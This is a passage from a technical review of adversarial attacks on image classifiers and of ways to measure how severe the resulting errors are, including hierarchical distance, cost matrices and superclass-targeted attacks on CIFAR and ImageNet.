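Lanus and colleagues tested their scores only on invented models. One always chose the furthest label in the tree, while a more cautious one tended to choose a parent group. Simple path length scored the first model 0.09 and the cautious one 0.79, which is the right order. But one variant, which divides by the score the predicted label would earn if it were correct, reversed that order when most of the weight lay near the leaves, with 0.77 for the first model and 0.62 for the cautious one. Lanus and colleagues advise designing the weights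 carefully, and the scores still need to be tested on real classifiers.

### Similarity from words

A tree also supplies few distinct values. Every vehicle in the invented tree is at distance 3 from a husky, so the tree can't settle whether fire engine or tow truck is the worse answer. Wu–Palmer similarity, which researchers often use with WordNet, takes account of how deep the labels lie:

$$\text{WUP}(a, b) = \frac{2 \times \text{depth}(\text{LCA}(a, b))}{\text{depth}(a) + \text{depth}(b)}$$

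If the root has a depth of 1, husky and malamute score (2 × 3) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, while husky scores 0.25 with both fire engine and tow truck. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* describes such ties as common among distant labels. A program that looks for the least similar label may pick one of the tied labels based on how it sorts the list. Someone also has to match every label in the dataset to the right WordNet entry by hand.

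That study replaces the tree with embeddings, lists of numbers that a trained model uses to represent words or images. It feeds each label's name to CLIP, or to BERT or TinyLLAMA, which learned from text alone. The similarity of two labels is then the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

$$\text{similarity}(a, b) = \frac{e(a) \cdot e(b)}{\|e(a)\|\,\|e(b)\|}$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the embeddings are (0.80, 0.60) for husky, (0.60, 0.80) for malamute and (0.96, −0.28) for fire engine, all of length 1. The similarity between husky and malamute is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the similarity between husky and fire engine is 0.768 − 0.168 = 0.60. Ties are rare because similarities vary continuously.

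The drawback is that nobody can inspect the reasons for a value the way they can trace a path in a tree. Names can also mislead a language model. When Liang and Davis asked one to describe ImageNet's labels, it sometimes mistook "hay", the animal feed, for the greeting "hey".

To score the result of an attack, the same study uses a dissimilarity metric based on rank. For each correct label, it lists the other labels from most to least similar according to the weights in the classifier's last layer. If $r(y, \hat{y})$ is the position of the predicted label on that list, with 0 for a correct answer, the metric is in essence

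$$\text{DM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{r(y_i, \hat{y}_i)}{C - 1}$$

for $C$ labels. Consider four ImageNet photographs. One keeps its correct label, and the others get labels in positions 1, 250 and 999. Their terms are 0, 0.001, 0.25 and 1, and the metric is about 0.31. If every image went to its nearest wrong label, the metric would be about 0.001.

Taking the mean over all images avoids the averaging trap, but it gives a low score to an attack that often fails, however bad its successes are. A more basic problem is that the metric uses the classifier's own weights, so it measures how far an attack moved the prediction by the classifier's standards, which may differ from a person's. If a classifier had learned to treat huskies and sleds as similar, confusing them would get a low score.

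Targeted attacks are useful for checking a source of similarity ratings. One study attacked three classifiers with five methods, each time aiming for the label that one source rated most similar to the correct one. The mean dissimilarity after the attacks was 0.12 for WordNet, 0.13 for CLIP, 0.19 for BERT and 0.22 for TinyLLAMA. Text alone seems to be a weaker guide to which things a vision model treats as similar, although these averages also depend on how often each attack worked.

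### Stating the harm directly

Every measure so far assumes that confusing similar classes is a mild error, which is sometimes wrong. The death cap, which can kill, and Caesar's mushroom, which people eat, belong to the same genus, so a biological tree of species puts them at distance 1. That distance is the same in both directions, even though labeling a death cap as a Caesar's mushroom may kill someone, while the reverse error only wastes a meal.

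Which mistake is worse also depends on what the classifier is used for. Lanus and colleagues give the example of a house cat that a classifier might label "dog" or "jaguar". "Dog" could be the worse label in a problem about DNA, because cats and jaguars are both felines, but "jaguar" would probably be worse on a trail camera that alerts animal control.

A cost matrix avoids the stand-in. Its entry $C(j, k)$ is the harm of predicting label $k$ when label $j$ is correct, with zeros for correct predictions. Nothing requires $C(j, k)$ to equal $C(k, j)$. The score is the mean cost:

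$$\text{mean cost} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C(y_i, \hat{y}_i)$$

This average is the top-1 error if the penalty for every wrong label is 1, and the mean hierarchical distance if the penalties are heights in a tree. In the mushroom example, the penalty is 1,000 for calling a poisonous mushroom edible and 1 for calling an edible one poisonous. These figures are invented, as are the two classifiers below, each tested on 100 mushrooms.

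| | Poisonous called edible | Edible called poisonous | Top-1 error | Mean distance | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 2 | 10 | 12% | 0.12 | 20.1 |
| Classifier Q | 0 | 40 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.4 |

P does better than Q on both top-1 error and hierarchical distance, but its mistakes are on average about fifty times as harmful. Rearranging the tree would help only a little. Grouping mushrooms by danger would put the two kinds further apart, but the distance between them would still be the same whichever label was correct. Lanus and colleagues do have scores that depend on which label is correct, but only when the labels are at different levels of the tree, not when both are leaves.

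The difference affects what a classifier should answer as well as how to score it. Given probabilities $p_j$, the expected cost of answering $k$ is

$$R(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{C} p_j\, C(j, k)$$

and the best answer is the one with the lowest $R$. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation* proves that if the costs are heights in a tree and one label has a probability above 50%, that label is always the best answer. The argument is short. Call the likely label $i$, take any rival $j$, and let $h$ be the height of their lowest common ancestor. Switching from $i$ to $j$ adds a cost of $h$ whenever $i$ is correct. It can save at most $h$ when some other label inside their shared group is correct, and it makes no difference when the correct label lies outside the group. Since $i$ is more likely than all the other labels combined, switching loses on balance.

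The mushroom costs break this rule. If a mushroom has a 95% chance of being edible and a 5% chance of being poisonous, the expected cost is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 for answering "edible" and 0.95 for answering "poisonous". "Poisonous" is therefore the better answer even though it is probably wrong, a result that no set of tree heights could produce.

An obvious drawback of a cost matrix is its size. ImageNet's 1,000 labels have 999,000 ordered pairs of different labels, so in practice someone must set costs for groups of labels instead. Ten groups need only 90 costs between groups, plus any that apply within a group. The right values depend on the application, and the matrix is only as reliable as the judgements used to set them. The same costs can be used in training as well as in testing.

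### Answers in free text

Multimodal language models describe an image in sentences, so there is no fixed list of labels on which to build a tree or a cost matrix. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, studied attacks that try to make such a model describe a different picture, chosen in advance. They had the model describe the altered image and the attacker's target image, and then had a language model rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack succeeds if the rating $s_i$ is above a threshold $\tau$:

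$$\text{success rate}(\tau) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i > \tau]$$

Suppose five attacks get ratings of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. The same model outputs give a success rate of 80% at a threshold of 0.3, 60% at 0.5 and 20% at 0.8. The mean rating, 0.54, does not depend on a threshold.

Nie and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for their main results, then varied it from 0.1 to 0.9 for two attacks on 19 models. Both attacks succeeded less often as the threshold rose. Their own attack succeeded more often than the older one over most of the range, so its lead doesn't depend on choosing 0.5. The size of that lead does depend on the threshold, and many success rates were close to zero at the strictest settings, so a success rate from such a study is hard to interpret without its threshold.

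Under its instructions, the rating model should score descriptions of the same subject from different perspectives, or with details missing, at 0.5 to 0.7, related but different descriptions at 0.3 to 0.5, and unrelated ones at 0.2 or less. The scale leaves a gap between 0.2 and 0.3, and two of its bands meet at 0.5, which is also the main threshold. The rating model must also ignore fine details, so it might well rate "a husky in the snow" and "a malamute in the snow" as nearly the same.

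These ratings measure how close the answer came to the attacker's target, not how wrong it was. A correct description of the original image could get a rating of 0.1, and so could a severe error that missed the target. Measuring severity would also require comparing the description of the altered image with a correct description of the original. Nie and colleagues found that answers matching the target can keep details of the original image, so even a high rating doesn't mean that the answer is entirely wrong.

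### When the "wrong" label is right

Every measure starts from a recorded correct label, and ImageNet's labels are incomplete. Russakovsky and colleagues explain that labelling every object in every picture would have been very expensive. The missing labels often matter, because Tsipras and colleagues had photographs re-annotated and found that about a fifth contained objects from more than one class.

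If the record omits a true label, a classifier that gives that label is wrongly marked as mistaken, and a severity score can count the mistake as a large one. For the husky pulling a sled, the answer "sled" has a distance of 3 in the invented tree, as high as "fire engine". Objects that appear in the same photograph are often far apart in a hierarchy, so these false mistakes are probably concentrated among the distant errors, which a severity measure is supposed to pick out. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the network classified 5.14% of fruit photographs as insects. Some of those photographs may have shown an insect on the fruit, and the score doesn't distinguish them from real mistakes.

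Near-duplicate labels also cause some correct predictions to be counted as mistakes. Liang and Davis removed "sunglass" and "projectile" from ImageNet because they were confused with "sunglasses" and "missile" in the annotations.

One remedy is to record a set $V(x)$ of valid labels for each photograph and measure the distance to the nearest of them:

$$d(x, \hat{y}) = \min_{v \in V(x)} d(v, \hat{y})$$

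With husky and sled both in the set, the distance for "sled" drops to 0. The distance for "fire engine" also drops, from 3 to 2, because a sled is a vehicle, even though there is no fire engine in the photograph. It would be better to give 0 to any label in the set and measure every other label from the main object, where annotators can agree on one. Even then, a true label can still be harmful. If an attack replaces "husky" with "sled", a program that watches the road for animals will miss the dog.

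## Where ordinary untargeted attacks send the prediction

An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier usually changes the prediction to a label that the classifier already ranked highly, even though any of the 999 wrong labels would count as a success. The new label is often similar in meaning to the correct one too, though less reliably. Much of this follows from where the boundaries between labels lie.

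### The nearest boundary

A network's logits are complicated functions of the image, but over a small enough change they behave almost like straight lines. If $g_i$ is the gradient of logit $z_i$ with respect to the image, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes that logit by about $g_i \cdot \delta$. A rival label $j$ draws level with the correct label $y$ when

$$(g_j - g_y) \cdot \delta = z_y - z_j$$

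The most efficient perturbation points in the direction of $g_j - g_y$, so the distance from the image to this boundary is

$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|g_y - g_j\|_2}$$

The numerator is the lead the rival class must make up, and the denominator is how fast that lead shrinks per unit of perturbation. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference's entries. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced an attack based on this idea, describes it geometrically. For a linear classifier, the images given a particular label fill a region with flat faces, and the smallest successful perturbation goes straight to the nearest face.

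The toy classifier has logits of 5 for husky, 4 for malamute and 0 for fire engine. Suppose the image has only two pixel values, and the gradients are (2, 1) for husky, (2, −1) for malamute and (−1, −3) for fire engine.

| Rival label | Lead to make up | Gradient difference | Distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malamute | 1 | (0, 2), length 2 | 0.5 |
| Fire engine | 5 | (3, 4), length 5 | 1.0 |

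With a budget below 0.5, no attack can change the label. Just above 0.5, the only possible error is malamute. A budget of 1.0 still isn't enough to make fire engine the top class. That takes about 1.11, because fire engine has to outscore malamute as well as husky.

Another label's boundary can be closer than the runner-up's. If the classifier also had a label "sled" with a logit of 2 and a gradient of (−4, −7), the lead would be 3 and the gradient difference would have a length of 10. The sled boundary would be only 0.3 away, closer than malamute's. Similar labels may also have similar gradients, which makes the denominator smaller and gives some protection against confusing them. The formula makes the runner-up a likely result, but only experiments can show how often attacks produce it.

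PGD doesn't look for the nearest boundary. It climbs the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j \neq y} p_j\,(g_j - g_y)$$

Each rival class influences the attack in proportion to its current probability. Malamute starts at 27% and fire engine at 0.5%, so malamute has about 55 times the weight, and its weight grows as the attack raises its probability. This favours the runner-up even when the perturbation budget is large enough to cause a more severe error.

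Croce and Hein (2020) used the same tendency when they designed AutoAttack. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, they limited its targeted attacks to the nine wrong labels with the highest scores on the clean image. That covers every wrong label on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. The limit saves a lot of computation and is sensible for testing whether the top label can change, but it is a poor way to test whether an image can be given an unrelated label, such as a husky classified as a fire engine.

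Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, distinguish three ways to choose a target: a random wrong label, the wrong label that is easiest to reach, or the one that is hardest. An untargeted attack roughly corresponds to the easiest. To save time on ImageNet, they estimated the easiest and hardest cases from 100 random targets. A sample of that size includes the easiest label only about one time in ten.

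### Runners-up and relatives on ImageNet

The most detailed count of where attacked predictions go comes from Ozbulak and colleagues. They used the same 19,025 photographs and seven networks, ranging from AlexNet to two vision transformers, as in their study of source images. They attacked the photographs with PGD and with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for a small $\ell_2$ perturbation that lifts a chosen label's logit above all others by a set margin. They counted the images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them. PGD produced 173,549 of these transferred adversarial examples and Carlini and Wagner's attack produced 115,695, for a total of 289,244.

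The new label was among the fooled network's top three predictions for the clean image in 59.6% of the examples, and among its top five in 71.1%. The correct label ranks first on the clean image, so the top three includes only two wrong labels and the top five only four. A wrong label drawn at random would be in the top three 0.2% of the time and in the top five 0.4% of the time. The choice of attack made little difference, with top-five shares of 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

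The new labels also tended to stay in the same group of the ImageNet hierarchy, though this depended heavily on the group. The chance column below gives the share that would stay if the wrong label were chosen at random.

| Group of the correct label | Labels in group | Stayed in group | Chance | In clean top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
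| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Motor vehicle | 22 | 47.2% | 2.1% | 79.3% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

Canines stayed within their group most often, but the group is large, which makes this more likely by chance. Felines stayed felines about 43 times as often as chance would predict, compared with 6.6 times for canines. Pictures of mechanisms almost never got the label of another mechanism, but most of their new labels were among the classifier's top five for the unattacked image. The classifier's own ranking therefore predicts the outcome of an attack even where WordNet's grouping does not.

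Dogs are also overrepresented in the broader groups. The average canine photograph produced about 21 transferred examples, compared with 15 for the average photograph overall, and canines account for 60% of mammal examples. Dogs don't explain the top-five result, since it was similar for organisms (72.8%) and man-made objects (70.2%).

These figures come from attacks that were targeted on the network that produced the image but untargeted on the network that it fooled. In their companion paper on source images, Ozbulak and colleagues explain that they aimed each attack at a random wrong label, trying up to five labels if the first ones failed. At every step they checked whether the image fooled any of the other six networks, and they saved the examples with the smallest perturbation.

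This makes the top-five share more impressive in one respect, because a random target is rarely a runner-up. But saving the smallest perturbation means the image has only just crossed a boundary of the second network, often the nearest one. Continuing the attack might have produced a less similar label.

There are other reasons not to treat 71.1% as a general rate. The $\ell_\infty$ budget for PGD was 38/255, almost five times the usual budget for CIFAR-10, although many of the saved perturbations may have been smaller. The count leaves out white-box attacks. The photographs, 38% of the validation set, were relatively easy. The newest of the seven networks were early vision transformers, so the percentages have to be measured again for a current model, although the boundary formula doesn't depend on the architecture.

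The count in the paper's text also probably has a mistyped digit. It is given as 215,717 examples in the top five, which would be 74.6% of the total, while 205,717 would give 71.1%.

### Equal severity per error, but more errors

Ma and colleagues compared a standard network with two that had adversarial training, meaning that they learned from attacked images. One of the two used TRADES, a version that penalises differences between the outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy. They attacked all three networks with 20 steps of white-box, untargeted PGD with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the share of misclassified images whose new label was still in the correct superclass, such as a ship labelled as an airplane.

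| Network | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5% | 80.0% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 75.6% | 35.6% | 39.1% |
| TRADES | 77.4% | 77.1% | 34.8% | 38.2% |

Ma and colleagues compare these rates with chance levels of 50% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for CIFAR-100. Excluding the correct label, which can't be an error, lowers the chance levels to 46.7% and 4.0%. Either way, attacked predictions stay in the superclass much more often than random errors would, and about as often as the network's ordinary mistakes.

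The CIFAR-100 shares don't match the accuracies reported elsewhere in the same paper. After the attack, the standard network gave 0.01% of images the correct label and 24.89% a label in the correct superclass, so only about 25% of its errors stayed within the superclass, not the reported 37%. The accuracies are also questionable, because they are identical for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255.

A separate set of $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-100 gives clearer evidence. Its accuracies imply that 35% of the standard network's errors stayed in the correct superclass on clean images, 34% with a budget of 0.25 and 32% with a budget of 0.5. For the adversarially trained network, the shares were 29%, 28% and 27%. Attacks seem to make the average error slightly worse, if they change it at all.

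Jeanneret and colleagues found much the same when they used a full tree instead of a single division into superclasses. Under 50 steps of PGD, the accuracy of their adversarially trained network on iNaturalist-H fell from 29.64% to 11.07%, but the average distance in the tree between the wrong prediction and the true species was 3.25 both before and after the attack. Based on their counts of the species in each group, a wrong species drawn at random would be at a distance of roughly 5.5. The errors were therefore milder than random ones, but not all were between closely related species, since two species at distance 3 share an order but not a family.

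They attacked only the images that the network had labelled correctly, so the average after the attack includes both the new errors and the old ones, which make up 79% of the total. Allowing for rounding, the new errors alone had an average distance between about 3.21 and 3.29, so the combined average is unlikely to be masking a large change. The average also changed little in networks trained for larger budgets. It stayed at 3.44 in one and went from 3.76 to 3.71 in another.

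A likely reason is that ordinary and adversarial errors happen at the same boundaries between classes. The clean photographs a classifier mislabels tend to fall just on the wrong side of a boundary, and an attack pushes more photographs across it.

The total harm still rises. Averaging over all images, which avoids the averaging trap, gives

$$\text{clean: } 0.7036 \times 3.25 \approx 2.29, \qquad \text{attacked: } 0.8893 \times 3.25 \approx 2.89$$

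That is an increase of about 26%, all of it from additional errors, since the severity of the average error didn't change.

The same distinction applies to a remark by Ma and colleagues, who write that, for lowering robustness at the level of superclasses, an image attacked with untargeted PGD is "just as ineffective as an unperturbed one". This is roughly true of the share of errors that stay in the superclass, but the accuracies they report show that it is not true of the number of images that leave it.

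| Network and dataset | Wrong superclass, clean | Wrong superclass, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 1.07% | 20.27% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 2.51% | 12.60% |
| Standard, CIFAR-100 | 17.43% | 75.11% |

On CIFAR-10, the untargeted attack made the standard network confuse animals and vehicles about 19 times as often, so an operator worried about such confusions would not call it ineffective. But Ma and colleagues were right that this kind of attack is a weak test of how many distant errors are possible, because its loss does not reward leaving the superclass.

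### Which labels get confused

A confusion matrix shows which labels replace which, unlike an average distance. It has one row for each correct label and one column for each predicted label. Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models*, made such matrices for CIFAR-10 networks under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. The matrix for the adversarially trained network had a clear block pattern. Attacks often changed the label from one animal to another, but almost never succeeded in changing it between a vehicle and an animal. The block pattern was weaker in the standard network.

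"Almost zero" describes single cells, and many small cells can add up. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with the same dataset and budget, 12.6% of images were assigned to the wrong superclass despite adversarial training. If that share of vehicle images were spread evenly over the six animal labels, each cell would hold only 2.1%, and a reader could easily conclude from the matrix that distant errors had disappeared.

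Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, found related patterns in adversarially trained networks on six datasets, including ImageNet. Confusions were roughly symmetric, so if attacks often turned cats into dogs, they also often turned dogs into cats. Attacks almost never turned dogs into trucks. On a dataset of house numbers, the most easily confused digits had similar shapes, such as 6 and 8. Digits have no superclasses, which suggests that attacks follow visual similarity and that groups based on meaning predict the errors when their members also look alike.

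Labels with close neighbours may also be easier to attack. In one of Tian and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, 25.3% of cats were still classified correctly under PGD, compared with 71.6% of automobiles. All four vehicle labels had higher accuracy than any of the six animal labels. Animals will then make up a larger share of successful attacks than of the dataset, and an animal has a greater number of similar labels to be mistaken for.

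*Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting* (2022) sums up the pattern in a section title, "Untargeted Adversaries are Targeted". It reports that attacked images of cats are usually classified as dogs, and that the features of cat and dog images lie close together near the end of a standard network. The paper proposes that the errors are uneven because some classes are more similar than others. This fits the boundary formula, but a plot of features can't establish the cause.

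The attack may cause part of the pattern. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, analysed 19 defended networks and found that existing untargeted attacks led to only a limited number of labels. They designed a new loss based partly on that finding, and it raised the attack success rate on all 19 networks. The older attacks had evidently missed some errors within the perturbation budget, so an empty cell in a confusion matrix shows only that the attack used didn't cause that error.

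### When the same image fools a second network

Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a transferred adversarial example gets the same wrong label from the second network as from the source network. If an attack makes the source network label a cat as a dog, they count the label "dog" from the second network as a same mistake and "frog" as a different mistake. They used only images that both networks had labelled correctly before the attack, from three datasets with ten classes each.

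In most of the transferred errors, the second network predicted the same wrong class as the first. Across the second networks, the rate of these shared errors rose almost exactly in proportion to the overall rate of fooling, with a correlation above 0.99. This weakens the simple safeguard of running two networks and sending the image to a person when they disagree. The safeguard would catch cases where the networks predicted different wrong classes or where the attack fooled only one of them, but it would miss cases where both predicted the same wrong class.

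Even nearly identical networks sometimes assigned the same adversarial image to different wrong classes. On one dataset, a single-step targeted attack caused this about 20% of the time between networks with the same architecture and initial weights. Larger perturbations more often led both networks to the same wrong class, but the rate at which their wrong classes differed stayed about constant or rose.

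Waseda and colleagues explain both results with non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict a class but people can't interpret. An attacked image of a cat may contain some patterns for dog and some for frog. Two networks that rely on the same patterns make the same mistake, while networks that weigh them differently may give different answers.

To test this, they created CIFAR-10 images meant to make a ResNet-18 network choose one wrong class and a VGG-16 network choose another. Both networks chose the intended classes for 95.4% of the images. They then trained new networks on these images, using one set of wrong labels at a time, and tested the new networks on ordinary photographs with correct labels, where guessing would score 10%.

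| Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classes chosen for the first ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Wrong classes chosen for the first VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

Three of the four networks learned to recognise real objects from labels that would look wrong to a person, so the perturbations must have contained useful patterns for both wrong classes. The ResNet-18 in the second row learned nothing, which may mean it couldn't pick up the patterns VGG-16 relied on.

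With only ten classes, mistakes cannot vary much in severity. The published version, *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2023), repeats the experiment in its supplement on photographs of 100 aircraft variants, such as the Boeing 737-700. Untargeted attacks still led both networks to the same wrong answer in many cases. When the second network gave a different wrong answer, it tended to be another aircraft from the same manufacturer as the first network's answer.

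Attacks aimed at a random variant had less predictable results. When these attacks were built on a ResNet-18 and fooled a VGG-16, both networks predicted the same wrong variant in only 6% to 10% of cases, depending on the attack. That is well above the 1% expected by chance, but far below the rate for untargeted attacks. The wrong predictions were also more often variants from a different manufacturer. Choosing a random target on the source network can therefore make transferred errors more varied, even when the second network doesn't predict the target label.

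## Attacks that aim for an unrelated class

When an untargeted attack turns a husky into a malamute, the same budget may also have been enough to turn it into a fire engine. The attack's loss doesn't distinguish between the two, so a mild result leaves the severe one untested. Let $x_A$ be the image that attack $A$ makes from $x$, and let $C(y, k)$ be the cost of predicting $k$ when $y$ is correct. Then

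$$\mathbb{E}\left[C(y, f(x_A))\right] \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} C(y, f(x+\delta))\right]$$

The left side is the expected cost under the attack, and the right side is the worst-case severity. The inequality holds because $x_A$ is one of the images within the budget, so its cost can't exceed the highest cost among them. The costs in this invented example of four husky photographs are heights in the small tree used earlier.

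| Photograph | Wrong labels within the budget | Result of a standard attack | Its cost | Worst cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | husky | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | malamute | malamute | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | malamute, tabby | malamute | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | malamute, fire engine | malamute | 1 | 3 |

The mean cost under the attack is 0.75, half the worst-case value of 1.5. The attack falls short even though it changes every label that can be changed and so gives the exact robust accuracy, the usual standard for judging an attack.

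The costs determine which labels a severity attack should target. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) sets the cost of an error to zero when an attacker has no significant incentive to cause it, leaving a set of harmful targets for each correct label. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) adds up costs instead of taking the maximum, so a photograph counts for more if an attacker could give it several harmful labels. The maximum seems the better measure of what one attack can do, because a classifier gives only one top label at a time.

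### The least likely label

Researchers noticed early that untargeted errors tend to be mild. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, thought untargeted attacks sufficient for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, where the classes are few and distinct. On ImageNet, they wrote, such attacks can produce "uninteresting misclassifications", such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Their remedy was to aim for the label that the classifier considers least likely for the clean image:

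$$y_{LL} = \arg\min_j\, p_j(x), \qquad x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x_t, y_{LL})\right)\right)$$

The iterative least-likely class method is targeted PGD without the random start. Kurakin and colleagues chose the least likely label as the target because they reasoned that, for a well-trained classifier, it is usually very different from the correct one, so the classifier might mistake a dog for an airplane. Each step changed every colour value by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attack ran for 20 steps when the total change to each value was limited to 16.

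They ran the attack on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and the model misclassified most of them even when the perturbations were fairly small. Their follow-up, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), reports an error rate above 99% for the iterative attack. But both papers count any wrong label as an error, even if the attack aimed for "airplane" and the model wrongly answered "malamute", so these rates don't show how often the attack reached its target.

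*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* objects to using the least likely label as the target because that label can depend on the background, on other objects in the photograph or on label noise, which makes it hard to explain or to compare between classifiers. It is also only one label, and probably one of the hardest to reach, so failing to reach it is little evidence that an attack couldn't reach the other 998 wrong labels. The least likely label need not be the most harmful either. For a photograph of a death cap, the dangerous label is an edible mushroom that looks like it, which an untargeted attack might well find.

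### Searching every label outside the superclass

Ma and colleagues replaced the single target with a search, which runs as follows for an image $x$ whose correct label belongs to a known superclass.

1. List all the labels outside that superclass.
2. Take a label from the list and run targeted PGD towards it from a fresh random start.
3. If the classifier gives the final image that label, stop and record a success.
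4. Otherwise cross the label off and try the next one. If none is left, record a failure.

On CIFAR-100, 95 labels lie outside any given superclass, so the search can require up to 95 separate attacks per image. Ma and colleagues therefore ran it on only 1,000 random test images. The clean and untargeted figures below cover the whole test set. The table gives the share of images that kept a label from the correct superclass. Each attack used 20 steps and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

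| Training | Clean | Untargeted PGD | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.6% | 24.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, untargeted attacks | 69.8% | 37.8% | 24.6% |
| Adversarial, targeted attacks | 75.0% | 41.3% | 22.1% |
| TRADES | 67.7% | 41.5% | 30.0% |

The search made the standard network predict a class outside the image's superclass for all 1,000 images tried. The adversarially trained networks also did much worse under the search, but they did not fail completely.

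The two middle rows change places. The network trained on targeted attacks, each aimed at a random label outside the superclass, scores better under untargeted PGD and worse under the search. Ma and colleagues rightly conclude that one should trust whichever attack gives the lowest accuracy, since each attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The reversal is less certain, because a difference of 2.5 percentage points on 1,000 images could be partly chance. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) also found that classifiers built on image networks trained on targeted attacks remained vulnerable to attacks designed to raise the expected cost.

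Ma and colleagues report identical untargeted results for budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, and the search figures suggest that the 4/255 results are wrong. At 4/255, the search left 43.3% of images in the right superclass for the network in the second row, more than the 37.8% reported for the untargeted attack, which is supposed to be weaker. The repeated numbers probably belong to 8/255, where runs of 50 to 200 steps gave nearly the same results.

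Ma and colleagues call the search a worst-case attack, but it can miss errors because it counts a success only when the final image gets the exact target label. If a run meant to turn a maple into a tank produces a bus, it counts as a failure, even though a bus is no closer to a maple than a tank is. In another test, on an undefended network that scores superclasses and specific labels in separate parts, the search left 3.3% of images in the right superclass after 200 steps per target. Attacking only the part that scores superclasses left none after 20 steps. On the adversarially trained version of that network, the search was the stronger attack, leaving 24.4% of images in the right superclass, compared with 30.0% for the attack on the superclass part.

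### Twenty superclass attacks compared

A full search is slow, and Kumano and colleagues worked largely on making it faster. They compared the full search with 19 new attacks on CIFAR-100 and on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. Four of the new attacks keep the search but try the labels with the highest clean logits first, and can stop after the first $k$. The other 15 drop the search and run a single attack with a loss that covers the whole superclass.

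Without an attack, the adversarially trained networks placed 76.5% of CIFAR-100 images and 64.2% of ImageNet images in the right superclass.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | Minutes | ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best untargeted attack | 43.1% | 2 | 26.1% | 2 |
| Best single superclass loss | 26.3% | 1 | 21.7% | 2 |
| Search, top label only | 28.2% | 1 | 27.5% | 2 |
| Search, top five labels | 25.7% | 7 | 21.9% | 9 |
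| Search, all labels, sorted | 25.4% | 138 | 20.6% | 1,530 |
| Search, all labels, fixed order | 25.4% | 170 | 20.6% | 2,030 |

On CIFAR-100, the best single loss came within a percentage point of the full search's result and took less than a hundredth of the time. Kumano and colleagues recommend such a loss, or a search with a small $k$, partly so that researchers without large computers can run the test. The full search left 25.4% of images in the right superclass, close to the 24.6% that Ma and colleagues found with a different network.

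On the standard networks, every search that used ordinary cross-entropy, even with one target, left 0% of images in the right superclass on both datasets. The best untargeted attacks left 26.5% on CIFAR-100 and 12.2% on ImageNet.

The ImageNet results are weaker evidence about severity than they seem. Kumano and colleagues grouped the 1,000 labels into 558 superclasses, an average of 1.79 labels each, so many superclasses hold only one or two labels. An attack that moves an image out of such a small superclass may only make the classifier confuse it with a similar class. The small superclasses also help explain why the untargeted attack did almost as well on ImageNet as the superclass attacks.

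The choice of loss matters a great deal. A simple one compares the highest logit inside the correct superclass $S(y)$ with the highest logit outside it:

$$L_{\max} = \max_{i \notin S(y)} z_i - \max_{i \in S(y)} z_i$$

This loss is positive exactly when the predicted class is outside the correct superclass. After 100 steps of attack with it, the adversarially trained CIFAR-100 network still placed 28.2% of images in the correct superclass. Kumano and colleagues suggest that oscillation makes the loss somewhat less effective, because pushing down the top label in the superclass can let another label in the superclass rise. The best loss in the table avoids this by pushing down all the superclass's labels at once, with each logit weighted by its probability.

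Another natural idea, adding up the cross-entropy losses of all the labels in the superclass, fails badly. After 100 steps it had lowered the standard network's superclass accuracy on CIFAR-100 only from 87.5% to 77.2%. Kumano and colleagues explain that the terms conflict, since each one lowers the probability of its own label and raises the others. A short calculation shows how bad the conflict is. If the superclass has $m$ labels, the slope of the summed loss with respect to the correct label's logit is

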